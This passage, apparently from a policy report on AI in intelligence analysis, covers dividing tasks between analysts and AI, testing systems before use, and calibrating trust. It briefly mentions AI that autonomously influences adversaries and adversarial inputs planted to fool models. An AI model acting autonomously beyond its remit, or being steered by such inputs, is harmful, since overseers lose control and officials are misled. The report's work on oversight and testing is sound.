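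- If an opponent could have shaped the input, analysts see the originals.
- If the task teaches them something important, they keep doing part of it themselves.

These precautions may use up all the time saved. Tomašev and colleagues accept this, and note that using AI for high-consequence tasks may take more resources than using a person, once monitoring is included.

Analysts should help to rate the tasks, but their preferences are a poor guide on their own. *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) explains people's preferences for delegating a task to AI with four factors: their motivation for doing the task, its difficulty, its risk and their trust in the AI. An analyst who enjoys writing and hates sorting messages will want to delegate the sorting, even if sorting is more instructive and harder to check.

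### The older idea of levels of automation

Many attempts to divide work between people and machines go back to *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The paper starts from the observation that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Its model separates four types of function a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each to a different degree.

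The degrees come from an earlier ten-point scale. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a complete set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person objects within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts without approval and reports less and less to the person, until at level 10 it operates with no human involvement. The classifier that sorts intercepts has a high level of automation for acquiring information, because it sorts without approval, but it has no part in choosing an action.

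Designers choose a level of automation by first considering its effects on people, including their workload, their situational awareness, how closely they monitor the machine and whether they lose skills. They then consider reliability and the consequences of errors. A machine that works well could therefore still be a bad choice if its operators would stop paying attention.

Generative AI fits this model badly. One answer can combine several functions. If an analyst asks a chatbot whether the army is preparing to attack, it may select the relevant calls, interpret them and recommend a conclusion in a single paragraph, so nobody can set a separate level for each step. The level also changes with the wording of the question. "Give me a few possible explanations" is roughly level 3 and "What is the best explanation?" is level 4, but the analyst may type both into the same tool within a minute.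 Finally, the scale shows who makes the choice but not how much the machine has influenced it. At level 4 the analyst can reject the recommendation, but has already read a fluent argument for it.

Before chatbots existed, some critics objected that the model's single scale makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. A summary that links each sentence to the exact moment in the recording is more automated than a stack of transcripts, yet it may give the analyst more control. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automated systems, agreed with a colleague that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. It still helps to separate a tool's functions and ask how automation affects people, though a single number for the whole tool is of little use.

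### Six tasks compared

The table applies the five criteria to six tasks from the example of the threatened attack. The ratings are judgements, and an agency would have to revise them after testing its own system on its own material.

| Task | Ease of checking | Cost of an error, and whether anyone can undo it | Exposure to deception | What the analyst learns | A sensible division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
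| Translation | Easy for a linguist, impossible for an analyst who doesn't know the language | High for a name, date or "not"; reversible while the recording exists | Low for the translation itself, though the speaker may be lying | Tone, slang and habits of speech | AI translates everything; a linguist checks each passage that supports a judgement |
| Triage | Easy for flagged items; rejected items need sampling | High and usually invisible; reversible only if the agency keeps the rejects | High, because opponents can avoid the words that attract attention | What normal traffic looks like | AI sorts; analysts read a random sample of the rejects |
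| Summarising | Fairly easy for what is there, slow for what is missing | Moderate to high; reversible until someone acts on it | High, because staged messages can dominate the summary | Details, doubts and contradictions | AI summarises background; analysts read the originals behind every important point |
| Finding links | Fairly easy for each link, hard for missed ones | High if a chance match casts suspicion on someone; hard to undo once other databases copy it | High, because spies use false identities and stage meetings | How the people and units fit together | AI proposes links and shows the records; an analyst confirms each one |
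| Proposing hypotheses | Analysts can test each idea against the evidence | Low for a bad idea, higher if it crowds out a good one | Moderate, because planted reports can suggest an explanation | How to think of alternatives | Analysts write their own list first; AI then adds to it |
| Drafting key judgements | Hard, and events may never settle the question | Very high; irreversible once an official acts | High, because every earlier deception can end up here | How to weigh evidence and commit to a view | The analyst writes; AI criticises and edits |

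Proposing hypotheses is a safer use of AI than triage, even though it sounds like the more human task. An analyst can see a silly hypothesis and cross it out, but nobody sees an intercept that triage wrongly discards. The Special Competitive Studies Project makes a similar point about scenarios, for which a model's answers need to be plausible more than explainable.

Machines can also help to test hypotheses. In an established technique called analysis of competing hypotheses, analysts compare each piece of evidence with every explanation to see which ones it contradicts. Six explanations and 50 reports require 300 comparisons, which is one reason busy analysts skip it. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief from May 2026 argues that AI can now do such testing at scale. This is a good use of AI, provided the analyst checks the few comparisons that decide between the leading explanations.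 But if the agent who reported the attack order is lying, the machine could make every comparison correctly and still favour the wrong explanation.

The CIA's plan for AI "coworkers" only partly fits the table. Checking a draft against tradecraft standards is a good use, because the analyst can accept or reject each criticism. Helping to draft key judgements is much riskier. According to Government Executive (2026), the tools would also help with triage and flag trends for analysts to examine. Analysts would therefore still need to sample what the tools reject.

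### Does AI do the routine work and leave the thinking to people?

Officials often describe the division of labour this way, and the 2024 report is an early example. Its workshop participants agreed that AI could take over "menial, low-value tasks", but that the models of the time lacked the "expert intuition" needed to connect scattered facts and explain them. The report also said that managers had banned generative AI or restricted it to narrow uses such as summarising documents. It urged them to plan for the models that would exist three to five years later.

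That advice holds up better today than the participants' view of what AI could do. Defense One reported in April 2026 that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which serves the US military, has put a language model called ChatDIA on a top-secret network, according to ExecutiveBiz. Models also reason far better than they did when the workshops met in late 2023 and early 2024, so a supposed inability to connect scattered facts is no longer a good reason to reserve that work for people. Better reasons, which will still apply as models improve, are that the results are hard to check, that opponents may have planted the facts and that analysts need the practice.

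The formula also misclassifies summarising. If each of the 40 intercepts has 50 sentences, the model must reduce 2,000 sentences to about 20. It has to leave out nearly everything, and each omission implies a judgement about what matters. Suppose a supply officer mentions, between two fuel orders, that he has cancelled his daughter's wedding on the 14th. A summary of fuel deliveries would probably omit the cancellation, though it may be the best clue to the date of the attack.

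An associate professor at the National Intelligence University, which educates IC staff, took this argument further in June 2026. Earlier technology mostly gave analysts more data faster. Generative AI, on this view, becomes a co-author because it influences how analysts frame a problem before they start to solve it. For example, an analyst might ask a model why a country's army is moving its brigades and get three explanations: an exercise, a bluff or an attack. The team might then debate only those three and never consider that the government is moving the brigades away from the capital because it fears a coup.

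The professor supports this with theory about how groups think but offers no experiment that measures the effect on analysts. The professor also asserts that AI cannot think, and cites a chatbot's answer about whether it can reason, which is very poor evidence. But the point about framing doesn't depend on that claim, because a list of options can narrow a debate whether or not its source thinks. The proposed remedies are practical. Analysts would record their prompts, mark what AI contributed, use several models, and keep colleagues whose job is to argue the opposite case.

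It may be hard to tell when such influence has gone too far. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that digital platforms that reward speed and easily readable results can gradually make deep understanding harder to sustain, and that this rarely shows up as an immediate error. If he is right, a team that counts mistakes each month could find no errors while its analysts understand less and less about the army they are watching.

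*AI and expertise* (September 2026), by a counterintelligence analyst who uses the pen name William Martin, instead describes intelligence itself as delegation. Policymakers can't attend a foreign government's meetings or read every report, so they delegate the observing and interpreting to an intelligence service. On this view, an analyst who gives work to AI is passing on part of a job that policymakers have already delegated, and still owes them an answer.

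The original question can get lost in a long chain of delegation. Tomašev and colleagues warn that when one AI agent passes work to another, small misunderstandings can spread because each agent carries out its instructions without questioning them. For example, suppose an adviser asks whether an army will attack this month. The analyst asks an agent to look for preparations, and that agent asks another to count fuel trucks. The second agent returns a correct count, but the adviser's time frame has been lost along the way.

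Delegation describes the work less well when the analyst doesn't yet know what to ask for. An analyst who orders a translation knows what a good one would look like, but one who asks for hypotheses wants ideas they hadn't expected, and the answer may change the question. Martin's idea of delegation therefore suits translation and triage, while the idea of a co-author suits hypotheses and drafting. Both ideas apply to summarising, because the analyst orders a specific product but that product affects what they think is important.

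William Schlickenmaier, a former CIA senior analyst, might object that all this takes the present workflow for granted. His *Software-Defined Intelligence* (September 2026) calls for rethinking the whole craft, with six forms of "software-defined intelligence" and new investments and policies to support them. He warns that without change, the intelligence community could become obsolete before it notices.

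The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* describes one form such a redesign could take, in which AI would help analysts record each step of their work and the main product would be a searchable log of the analysis. A finished paper leaves out most of that work, including the explanations the analyst considered and the doubts about sources.

Such a log would make several tasks in the table easier to check, which is a strong argument for it. An agency would still have to choose which tasks to give the machine. The president's adviser has ten minutes and will want a short answer, so a person or a model still has to select a few lines from the log. An agency that redesigns its workflow can judge its new tasks by the same criteria.

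### Snow Globe, a war game with AI assistants

The CIA has tested dividing work between people and AI in a war game, where mistakes do little harm. Snow Globe is a system built by In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for the CIA and other agencies. It uses language models to run open-ended games, in which players can describe any action instead of choosing from a menu. The software can advise players, act as allies or enemies, invent new events and judge the outcome.

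In the same issue of *Studies in Intelligence*, Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues describe the first game that In-Q-Tel and the CIA designed together. In April 2025, six players worked with each other and with AI assistants on a response to a geopolitical crisis. They chose their assistants from six personas, including a pacifist, an aggressor and a tactician focused on immediate problems.

The players used the assistants for six purposes: getting to know the scenario, looking up facts, explaining concepts, comparing courses of action, organising information, and writing recommendations. These range from tasks that are easy to check to work close to the final decision. The players' use changed as the game went on, and the article mentions no rule about where the assistants' work should stop. A team at an agency could drift in the same way, first using a tool to look things up and later asking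 it what to recommend.

The choice of model also affected the advice. In earlier tests, the small model Mistral 7B often favoured diplomatic negotiation, even when its assigned persona should have preferred something else. GPT-3.5, a larger model, did this less. The team used the larger GPT-4o for the April game. An office that picks a small model because it runs on cheap hardware may be changing the options its analysts see.

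The players rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average, and three-quarters said their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. Three-quarters of six players would be four and a half, so not all of them can have answered that question, and the published figures fit four respondents. All the respondents agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate", but that measures only their impression. Every player had an assistant, so the game can't show whether people would have done better or worse without one.

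In the chat logs, only one of the six players asked the assistant for its sources and reasoning, and that player had much more experience of writing prompts than the rest. The other five could have asked the same questions. When a team rates a task as easy to check, it should therefore also ask whether anyone will check it.

AI errors also matter less in a war game. The article treats the models' tendency to invent plausible details as an advantage because the game needs fictional events, but an analyst writing about a real army needs accurate details. The game is better suited to comparing ways of working. For example, one group could list its own hypotheses before consulting the AI while another started from the AI's list, and the organisers could compare the range of ideas.

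Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, who co-wrote the article, have much larger ambitions for AI. In a separate article in the issue, they propose three phases for its use in intelligence. AI first automates repetitive tasks while officers verify its output, then becomes a collaborator, and finally acts as a strategic partner that "autonomously detects and exploits opportunities to influence adversarial behavior". People would still provide oversight and make final decisions. But the third phase goes well beyond analysis and does badly on the criteria of cost and reversibility. Unlike the players in April, who could have restarted their game, a government that misreads a covert signal may move its troops before it notices the mistake.

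## Testing a system before analysts rely on it

Once a team has chosen a task for an AI system, it has to run an acceptance test to find out how often the system gets that task wrong. The system must pass this test before anyone uses it for real work. Intelligence agencies publish very little about how they run these tests, but the steps are much the same as for other software that sorts or writes.

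### Deciding what is good enough

The testers begin by writing down the task and the worst result they would accept. "Finds calls about fuel" is too vague to test. A better statement for the threatened attack would be that the classifier must sort telephone calls between supply units in one language, miss no more than 5 relevant calls in 100, and flag no more calls than six linguists can read in a shift. The team should settle these numbers before it sees any results. Otherwise, if an expensive system misses 12 relevant calls in 100, managers will be tempted to decide that 12 is acceptable.

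The right limit depends partly on what happens without the system. If linguists working alone miss 15 relevant calls in 100, a classifier that misses 12 is an improvement. Testers should therefore measure the linguists on the same calls. If nobody listens to most of the calls, even a mediocre classifier may be worth having, provided analysts don't treat a lack of flags as evidence that nothing is happening.

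### Building the test set

A test set, a collection of items for which the testers already have the right answers, should come from the agency's own material. A supplier's demonstration on clear studio speech reveals little about how a system will handle two sergeants shouting over an engine. Two linguists label each call separately, and a third settles any disagreement. The testers should record how often the first two agree. If the two linguists disagree on one call in ten, a two-percentage-point gap between rival systems means very little.

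Small test sets give imprecise results. A classifier that finds 19 of 20 relevant calls scores 95 per cent, but its true rate could plausibly be from about 76 to 99 per cent. If it finds 95 of 100, the range narrows to about 89 to 98 per cent. The testers also need to divide the set, using one part to adjust the system and keeping the other for the final measurement. Otherwise they will measure how well the system fits the calls they used to adjust it.

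A harder problem is that the agency's examples of relevant calls include only those that somebody has already found. The quartermaster's call about fuel would probably be missing from the test set because its slang was unfamiliar, which is also why the classifier missed it, so the test would make the classifier look better than it is. Linguists can help by recording new examples with words that supply officers might use. The testers can also include calls found in other ways, such as through an agent's tip about a telephone number.

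### Precision, recall and rare messages

Precision and recall measure how well a filter sorts. Precision is the share of flagged items that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant items that the filter flags.

A filter whose error rates sound excellent can still flag mostly irrelevant messages. Suppose 1,000,000 messages arrive and 100 of them matter. A filter with 95 per cent recall finds 95 of the 100. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 999,900, analysts receive 9,999 irrelevant messages as well, or 10,094 flagged messages in total. The filter's precision, the share of flagged messages that matter, is 95 divided by 10,094, or about 0.9 per cent. Analysts therefore read about 105 irrelevant messages for each relevant one.

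This filter is still useful, because it cuts a million messages to about ten thousand and loses only five that matter. But other ways of reporting its performance hide the false alarms. Its accuracy, the share of all messages sorted correctly, is 99 per cent, but a filter that flagged nothing would score 99.99 per cent. Precision is also misleading when measured on a balanced test set. With 100 relevant and 100 irrelevant messages, the same filter flags 95 of the first group and one of the second, so its precision appears to be 99 per cent. Testers should therefore measure how often the filter misses relevant messages and how often it flags irrelevant ones, then recalculate precision for the proportion of relevant messages they expect in real traffic.

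Most filters give each message a score and flag everything above a threshold. Raising the threshold removes false flags but also loses messages that matter. The first row of the table shows the filter just described, and the other two show stricter settings with invented figures. Testers would have to measure the real trade-off.

| Threshold | Relevant messages found | False flags | Precision | Recall | Reading time at one minute each |
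|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 95% | 168 hours |
| Medium | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% | 80% | 18 hours |
| High | 50 | 100 | 33% | 50% | 2.5 hours |

Moving from the low to the medium threshold saves 150 hours of reading but misses 15 more messages that matter, any of which could be the order to attack. The better choice depends on how much the team can read. With 20 hours available, analysts could read only 1,200 of the 10,094 messages flagged at the low threshold. Reading in no particular order, they would find about 11 that matter. At the medium threshold, they could read every flagged message and find 80.

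The team could also add a second filter, perhaps a slower language model that examines only the 10,094 flagged messages. If it kept 95 per cent of the relevant ones and 1 per cent of the others, analysts would receive about 90 relevant messages and 100 false ones, and precision would rise to 47 per cent. This assumes that the two filters' errors are independent, which is optimistic, since both could easily flag an irrelevant message that mentions diesel many times.

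### Checking generated text against its sources

A summary has no single right answer, so testers break it into separate claims. For example, "The 4th Brigade ordered 60,000 litres of diesel on Tuesday" makes claims about a unit, a quantity, a product and a day. A checker compares each claim with the original intercepts and marks it as supported, contradicted or not mentioned. The share of supported claims is a kind of precision.

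To measure omissions, analysts read the intercepts and list the facts that any good summary would have to include. They must do this before they see the machine's summary, because fluent text can persuade a reader that the facts it contains are the ones that matter. The testers then count how many of the listed facts appear in the summary, which is a kind of recall. Some errors should cause a failure on their own, because a summary with 30 correct claims and one missing "not" may be worse than no summary.

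Checking hundreds of summaries in this way takes weeks, so testers may want another model to do the marking. They would need to compare a sample of its marks with those of people. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, used a model to grade answers and then had a second model, from another company, audit the answers marked wrong. Only 3 per cent of these turned out to be possibly correct. That is reassuring, but their questions had short, definite answers, unlike the task of summarising 40 intercepts.

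### Asking the same question again

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so one good answer proves little. Kelly and colleagues at Google designed a test to measure this inconsistency. Its 544 easy questions are in 136 groups, each with an original question and three variants with small changes, such as different names, a new order of clauses or another picture. At least three of four people had solved each original question without help.

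The researchers put every question to 18 models six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time. They then calculated how often a model would be right on all four tries at each of a question's four versions, or 16 answers in total. The average for the same five models fell to 86 per cent. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 6.6 percentage points on single tries but by 29.4 points when all 16 answers had to be right.

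Repeating a question would not have exposed all of these failures. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8 per cent of the time and got 16 answers in a row right 92 per cent of the time. If its errors had been random, the second figure would have been only about 70 per cent. It was higher because the errors were concentrated in a few questions, which the model tended to get wrong every time. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from such questions and half from questions that a model got right on some tries and wrong on others. Among the 12 best models, most groups with any failure had only one troublesome version out of four, so a tester who tried a single wording could easily have missed it.

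Testers could give the intercept summariser the same request five times, run it again with the intercepts shuffled, and then reword the request. They should also change a fact in the intercepts and check that the summary changes with it. In 8 per cent of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model had overlooked the detail that mattered and either answered the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. A summariser with the same fault might describe an army's usual autumn exercise and omit the one order that was different this year.

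These results are a reason to test for consistency, but they do not give an error rate for intelligence work. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so the test is harder for models than a random set of easy tasks. The models also worked without tools such as search. About 73 per cent of wrong answers came from misreading pictures, mainly by misjudging positions and directions or miscounting objects. An agency that wants a general-purpose model to count trucks in a satellite photograph should therefore test that separately, however well the model handles text.

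### Trying it with users, approving it and testing it again

A system can pass all these tests and still fail in an office. The safest first trial is to run it alongside the existing work for a few weeks without letting analysts use the results. The testers can then compare its flags and summaries with what the analysts found. Next, a small group uses the system on real questions, and the testers record how long its members take to check an output and whether they notice planted errors. The testers need a separate comparison to measure whether analysts and the system together outperform either one alone.

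Approval should then cover only what the team tested. The record should list the model version, the threshold, the languages and source types, the instructions that accompany each request and, where there is one, the setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. Kelly and colleagues found that lowering this setting alone could nearly halve a model's consistency score. Claude Sonnet 5.5's score fell from 68 to 35 per cent. If an administrator lowers the setting to save money, the approval no longer covers the system that analysts are using.

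The team tests again whenever the model, its settings or the incoming data change. Rerunning a fixed set of questions can reveal changes in the system, but the team also needs fresh material to detect changes in the world, such as a new code word for fuel. Reading a random sample of rejected messages helps when relevant messages are fairly common, but it finds almost none when they are rare. The filter in the example rejects 989,906 messages, five of which matter, so a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 5 per cent chance of containing even one of those five. Analysts would do better to read the messages just below the threshold, and testers can add known relevant messages to the stream to see whether the filter catches them. Even these methods could miss a message in unfamiliar slang, because the filter may give it a very low score.

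### Rating a system against the analytic standards

In *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation*, Blasch, Sung and Nguyen (2021) proposed a scorecard, MAST, to rate whether a system helps analysts meet the standards for sourcing, uncertainty and alternatives in Directive 203. Error rates don't measure this. MAST grew out of an exchange programme between the government and companies. It scores a system from 0 ("poor") to 3 ("excellent") on each of the directive's nine standards. The criteria are adapted from the form that the Department of Homeland Security uses to evaluate human analysts' work.

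Suppose a system groups reports by topic and summarises each topic. It would do well on separating evidence from judgement if it labelled its summaries as machine-made, linked them to the reports it used and came with documents explaining its assumptions. It would do badly on considering alternatives if the reports were unclear and it offered only one way to group them.

Blasch and colleagues filled in the scorecard for three existing systems as illustrations, not formal tests. One system linked chat messages to objects moving in surveillance video. It scored 3 for sourcing but 0 for alternatives. They considered the 0 acceptable because users working in real time had no time to weigh options. WATCHMAN, a system for searching and combining many kinds of source, scored 2 or 3 on every standard.

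A system could score highly on MAST and still miss half the messages that matter, because some of the scores are not based on measured performance. WATCHMAN got full marks for alternatives because it provides its "top 20 assessments", but all twenty could rest on the same mistaken assumption. The video system got full marks for accuracy because users could check its results by eye, without any figure for how often it was right.

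MAST is still useful for checking what a system lets an analyst see. Before signing a contract, a buyer who notices a 0 for sourcing can ask the supplier to add links. Blasch and colleagues call the scorecard a first step and leave users to decide what score is good enough. Experiments have since examined whether MAST ratings affect people's trust in a system, which is a separate question from whether the ratings are correct.

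### NGA's scheme for accrediting models

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, has the best-known public scheme for approving models. In 2024 it began a pilot called the Accreditation of GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) AI Models, or AGAIM. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, said a wrong identification could mean the country had to make "some sort of an apology", according to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024). He intended the pilot to lead eventually to common standards across the Defense Department.

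Accreditation "evaluates the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures", according to NGA's launch announcement (2024). Checking the test procedures is valuable because a badly designed test can make any model look good. But a careful team can still produce a model that fails to recognise trucks under snow, so a unit that wants to use an accredited model in a northern winter would have to try it on winter images first.

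By May 2026 NGA had moved on to a campaign for computer vision models, which find objects in images. It invited companies to join a 90-day process to validate their algorithms, and those with accredited models might have an advantage in winning contracts, according to isstracker.pl's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. The campaign was to run until 21 July, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026). No results appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell how many models passed or what score they needed.

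In May, NGA was also still finishing a wider framework for its use of AI, which its director promised to release "very soon" (Breaking Defense, 2026). She said it would cover buying and using the technology as well as "maturing AI governance" (Via Satellite, *Enabled by AI, NGA Director Focused on Mission, Transformation, and Workforce*, 2026).

NGA has said much more about speed than about errors. In written testimony to a House subcommittee, its deputy director, Markham (2026), said that NGA Maven, its automatic object-detection platform, produces millions of detections and has more than 30,000 active users. Military commands reported that it had cut the time needed to find objects of interest by up to 80 per cent in some cases. The testimony gives no precision or recall, so readers can't tell how many of the detections were correct. NGA may well have these figures and keep them secret,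 since a published miss rate would help opponents hide.

### What US law and Memorandum 11 require

Section 3334m of title 50 of the US Code, in the current text reproduced by congress.wiki, requires the director of national intelligence to set minimum guidelines for evaluating how AI models perform. The law suggests that the guidelines cover continuous monitoring, the conditions for retraining or retiring a model, audits, and tests of whether an attacker could disrupt a model or extract private data from it. It also suggests that they set out how agencies write performance targets and enforce them in contracts with suppliers. The same policies must apply as far as possible to publicly available models that agencies run on classified systems.

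A newer, more specific subsection requires the IC's chief AI officer, or another officer chosen by the director, to set standards for testing models "in proportion to risk". The standards must include benchmarks and methods for common uses, and the law names machine translation, object detection and object recognition. All three usually have answers that a specialist can check. Summarising and drafting are harder to test. The law doesn't name them, but they are now common enough to fall within its general wording. The chief AI officer must also set standards for secure computers on which agencies can test models before buying them.

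A copy of the U.S. Code's *Additional responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for artificial intelligence policies*, last checked for updates on 19 December 2025, does not yet include the subsection on testing, which Congress most likely added through the defence authorisation act enacted that month. The law sets no pass mark and does not require anyone to publish the standards or results.

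Directive 505 exempts tests of a product that an agency is considering buying, as long as nobody uses the product in operations, so testers can try several products without first getting each one approved. The ODNI directive's rule on continued testing is aimed at "unexpected performance shifts", and each agency may decide how often to test. Testers need advance approval from the agency's chief AI officer to attack their own system, for example by feeding it messages written to fool it.

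Memorandum 11 required the secretary of war, acting through the NSA's director, and the director of national intelligence to submit common testing methods to two White House officials by 3 October 2026. It also calls for a test range for national security uses of AI, if Congress provides the money.

No public version of the methods had appeared by early December. The memorandum calls for publication only "where appropriate", so it is not publicly known whether they exist. In October, NSA (2026) published guidance on preparing for and managing "super intelligence related incidents". Croxton (2026) explained in *'Super Intelligence'* that this is President Trump's new term for AI. Guidance on incidents helps an organisation after something has gone wrong, but it does not replace a common way of testing a translation model before analysts use it.

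Nguyen and Horowitz wrote in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) that "a standard is only as good as the means to verify it". Until the common methods appear, two agencies could both report that a model has 95 per cent recall and mean different things. One might have tested it on clear recordings of a major language, and the other on noisy calls in a local dialect.

### Where testing runs out

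To test how a model handles questions that have no known answer yet, testers could use past crises, for example by giving it the reports available before an invasion and asking what would happen. But if the model was trained on news and history books, its training data may include the outcome, so a correct answer wouldn't show that it had judged the evidence well. Secret episodes that never reached the press make better tests, as do events that happened after the model's training ended. There are few of either, so it may be hard to tell whether a correct forecast was luck.

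For open questions, testing parts of the work is more realistic. Testers can check whether a draft cites reports that exist, whether it mentions the report that contradicts its conclusion, and whether its stated confidence falls when they remove the best source. A draft can pass these checks and still reach the wrong conclusion. The checks also don't show whether a source is genuine, so detecting forgeries needs separate tests.

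Secrecy both helps and hinders testing. Once test questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then score well on them without being better at the task. For this reason, Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their 544 questions. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement laboratory, took a similar approach in July 2026 with a platform that grades models on exclusive data. Intelligence agencies have plenty of material that no supplier has seen, but a supplier without security clearance can't examine the intercepts on which its model failed. Testers can write harmless imitations of those intercepts for the supplier, but each one reveals a little of the test.

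Suppliers also change their models, sometimes at short notice. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing their questions, but Google retired it and redirected requests to a newer model before the main evaluation began. They had to leave the retired model out of their results, even though they worked for Google. An analytic team could similarly find that the model it had approved was no longer available.

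To prevent this, Memorandum 11 tells agencies to use contracts or other means to ensure that no company can materially modify a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This rule is easiest to enforce when agencies run their own copy of the model, because they can check that the files have not changed. When the model runs on a supplier's computers, they depend largely on the supplier's word and on rerunning their own tests.

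Government-wide testing can give some warning about new models. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that the NSA had a key role in a new voluntary programme for testing them, though its deputy director did not name the participating companies. Even a thorough general test would not show how a new version handles supply officers' slang. The agency therefore needs to keep the old version running until the new one has passed the same acceptance test, and its contract should guarantee enough time to complete that test.

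## Matching analysts' trust to the system's reliability

An acceptance test shows how often a system is wrong, but not whether a particular output is wrong. Analysts have to accept, check or reject each output, often within a minute, and their trust in the system influences that choice. Calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the system's reliability on the task at hand, is a better aim for an agency than simply more trust, even when the system is good. An analyst with calibrated trust might accept the translation of a typed fuel order after a glance, but replay the whole recording when the same model translates two sergeants shouting over an engine.

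### Too much trust and too little

According to *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a paper on how the US military works with intelligent machines, people who trust a capable system too little leave it unused and lose time, while people who trust a limited or untested system too much rely on it where it fails.

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the analyst acts on a wrong output, for example by copying a wrong delivery date into a draft although the recording is one click away. In an error of omission, the analyst fails to act because the system raised no alarm, for example by reporting no sign of fuel moving after the classifier flagged nothing. Managers can look for errors of commission by checking the logs for analysts who accept long summaries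 within seconds, never open the sources and rarely change a word. Errors of omission leave almost no trace because the logs don't list the calls an analyst never thought to look for.

Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's output even though it is more accurate than the alternative. It leads analysts to abandon expensive tools after the first month or to duplicate the machine's work. A linguist might retranslate every page to be safe, for example, which is easy to mistake for diligence. *MULTI-CASE* (2024), which describes a prototype for investigators, reports that experts were "rather unforgiving" when the machine's results were unexpected or contradictory, especially experts with no specific training on the system.

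Both failures can kill people. In 2003, two accidents in which Patriot missile systems misidentified friendly aircraft caused three deaths. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, trace them to a chain of human and machine failures, made easier by a habit of leaving the system on its automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

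### One system and two analysts

Suppose a model extracts the delivery date from each of 100 intercepted fuel orders and gets 80 right. Analyst A accepts 90 of the dates, of which 76 are right and 14 wrong. Analyst B is more suspicious and accepts 70, of which 66 are right and 4 wrong. Each analyst redoes the rejected dates from the recordings and gets 70 per cent of them right. A redoes 10 and gets 7 right, for a total of 83 correct dates. B redoes 30 and gets 21 right, for a total of 87.

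The over-reliance rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the analyst accepts. The under-reliance rate is the share of its correct outputs that the analyst rejects. The table gives both rates for A and B, and for three simpler ways of working.

| Way of working | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Items redone | Correct at the end | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
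| Accept everything | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 100% | 0% |
| Analyst A | 76 | 14 | 10 | 83 | 70% | 5% |
| Analyst B | 66 | 4 | 30 | 87 | 20% | 17.5% |
| Reject 30 at random | 56 | 14 | 30 | 77 | 70% | 30% |
| Redo everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 70 | 0% | 100% |

B rejects more than three times as many good outputs as A but still does better, because 16 of the 30 dates B rejects are wrong. Suspicion alone would not have helped. An analyst who rejected 30 dates at random would end with only 77 correct, fewer than one who accepted everything. Knowing the system's overall accuracy isn't enough either. An analyst who accepted 80 dates at random, because the system is right 80 per cent of the time, would end with 78.

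Rejecting an output helps only if the analyst's own attempt is more likely to be right. If the analysts got only half of the redone dates right, A and B would tie at 81. That could easily happen, because a recording too noisy for the model may be too noisy for a person. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) similarly notes that calibrating trust makes no difference when the person and the machine perform well and badly on the same items.

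B gets four more dates right than A but, at five minutes a recording, spends 100 minutes more. The National Academies committee notes that relying on a system that is worse than a person can be sensible if it frees that person for more important work. A's way of working might therefore be better for routine deliveries, but B's is safer if one of the dates could reveal when the army will attack.

### Why a trust survey is not enough

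Konaev and colleagues describe how researchers measure trust through questionnaires, behaviour such as taking the system's advice, brain activity and facial expressions. Questionnaires are the easiest for an agency to use, but a high score doesn't show whether analysts accept the right outputs. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. They argue that neither trust scores nor counts of how often people follow advice can show this. For example, an agency that counted accepted outputs would rate an analyst who accepts 90 per cent of them above one who accepts fewer but is better at rejecting the wrong ones.

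To calculate the over-reliance and under-reliance rates, an agency has to know which outputs were right. It can have specialists re-examine a random sample of the outputs analysts accepted and another of those they rejected. This is practical for translations, dates and objects in photographs, but much harder for summaries and impossible for many forecasts.

The research has two weaknesses as a guide to analysts' trust. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Most of the studies also had people work in several steps, typically giving their own answer before seeing the machine's. Office tools usually show the machine's output straight away, so laboratory figures may understate how much analysts defer to it.

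### Studies with intelligence professionals

Few studies of trust in AI involve professional intelligence analysts, and those that do are small. *Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis* (Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues, 2022) evaluated CISpaces, a tool in which analysts link evidence and conclusions in a diagram. The software works out which hypotheses are consistent with the evidence and records where each item came from. Six expert analysts from Britain and the United States watched a ten-minute video of the tool and answered 35 multiple-choice and 17 open questions.

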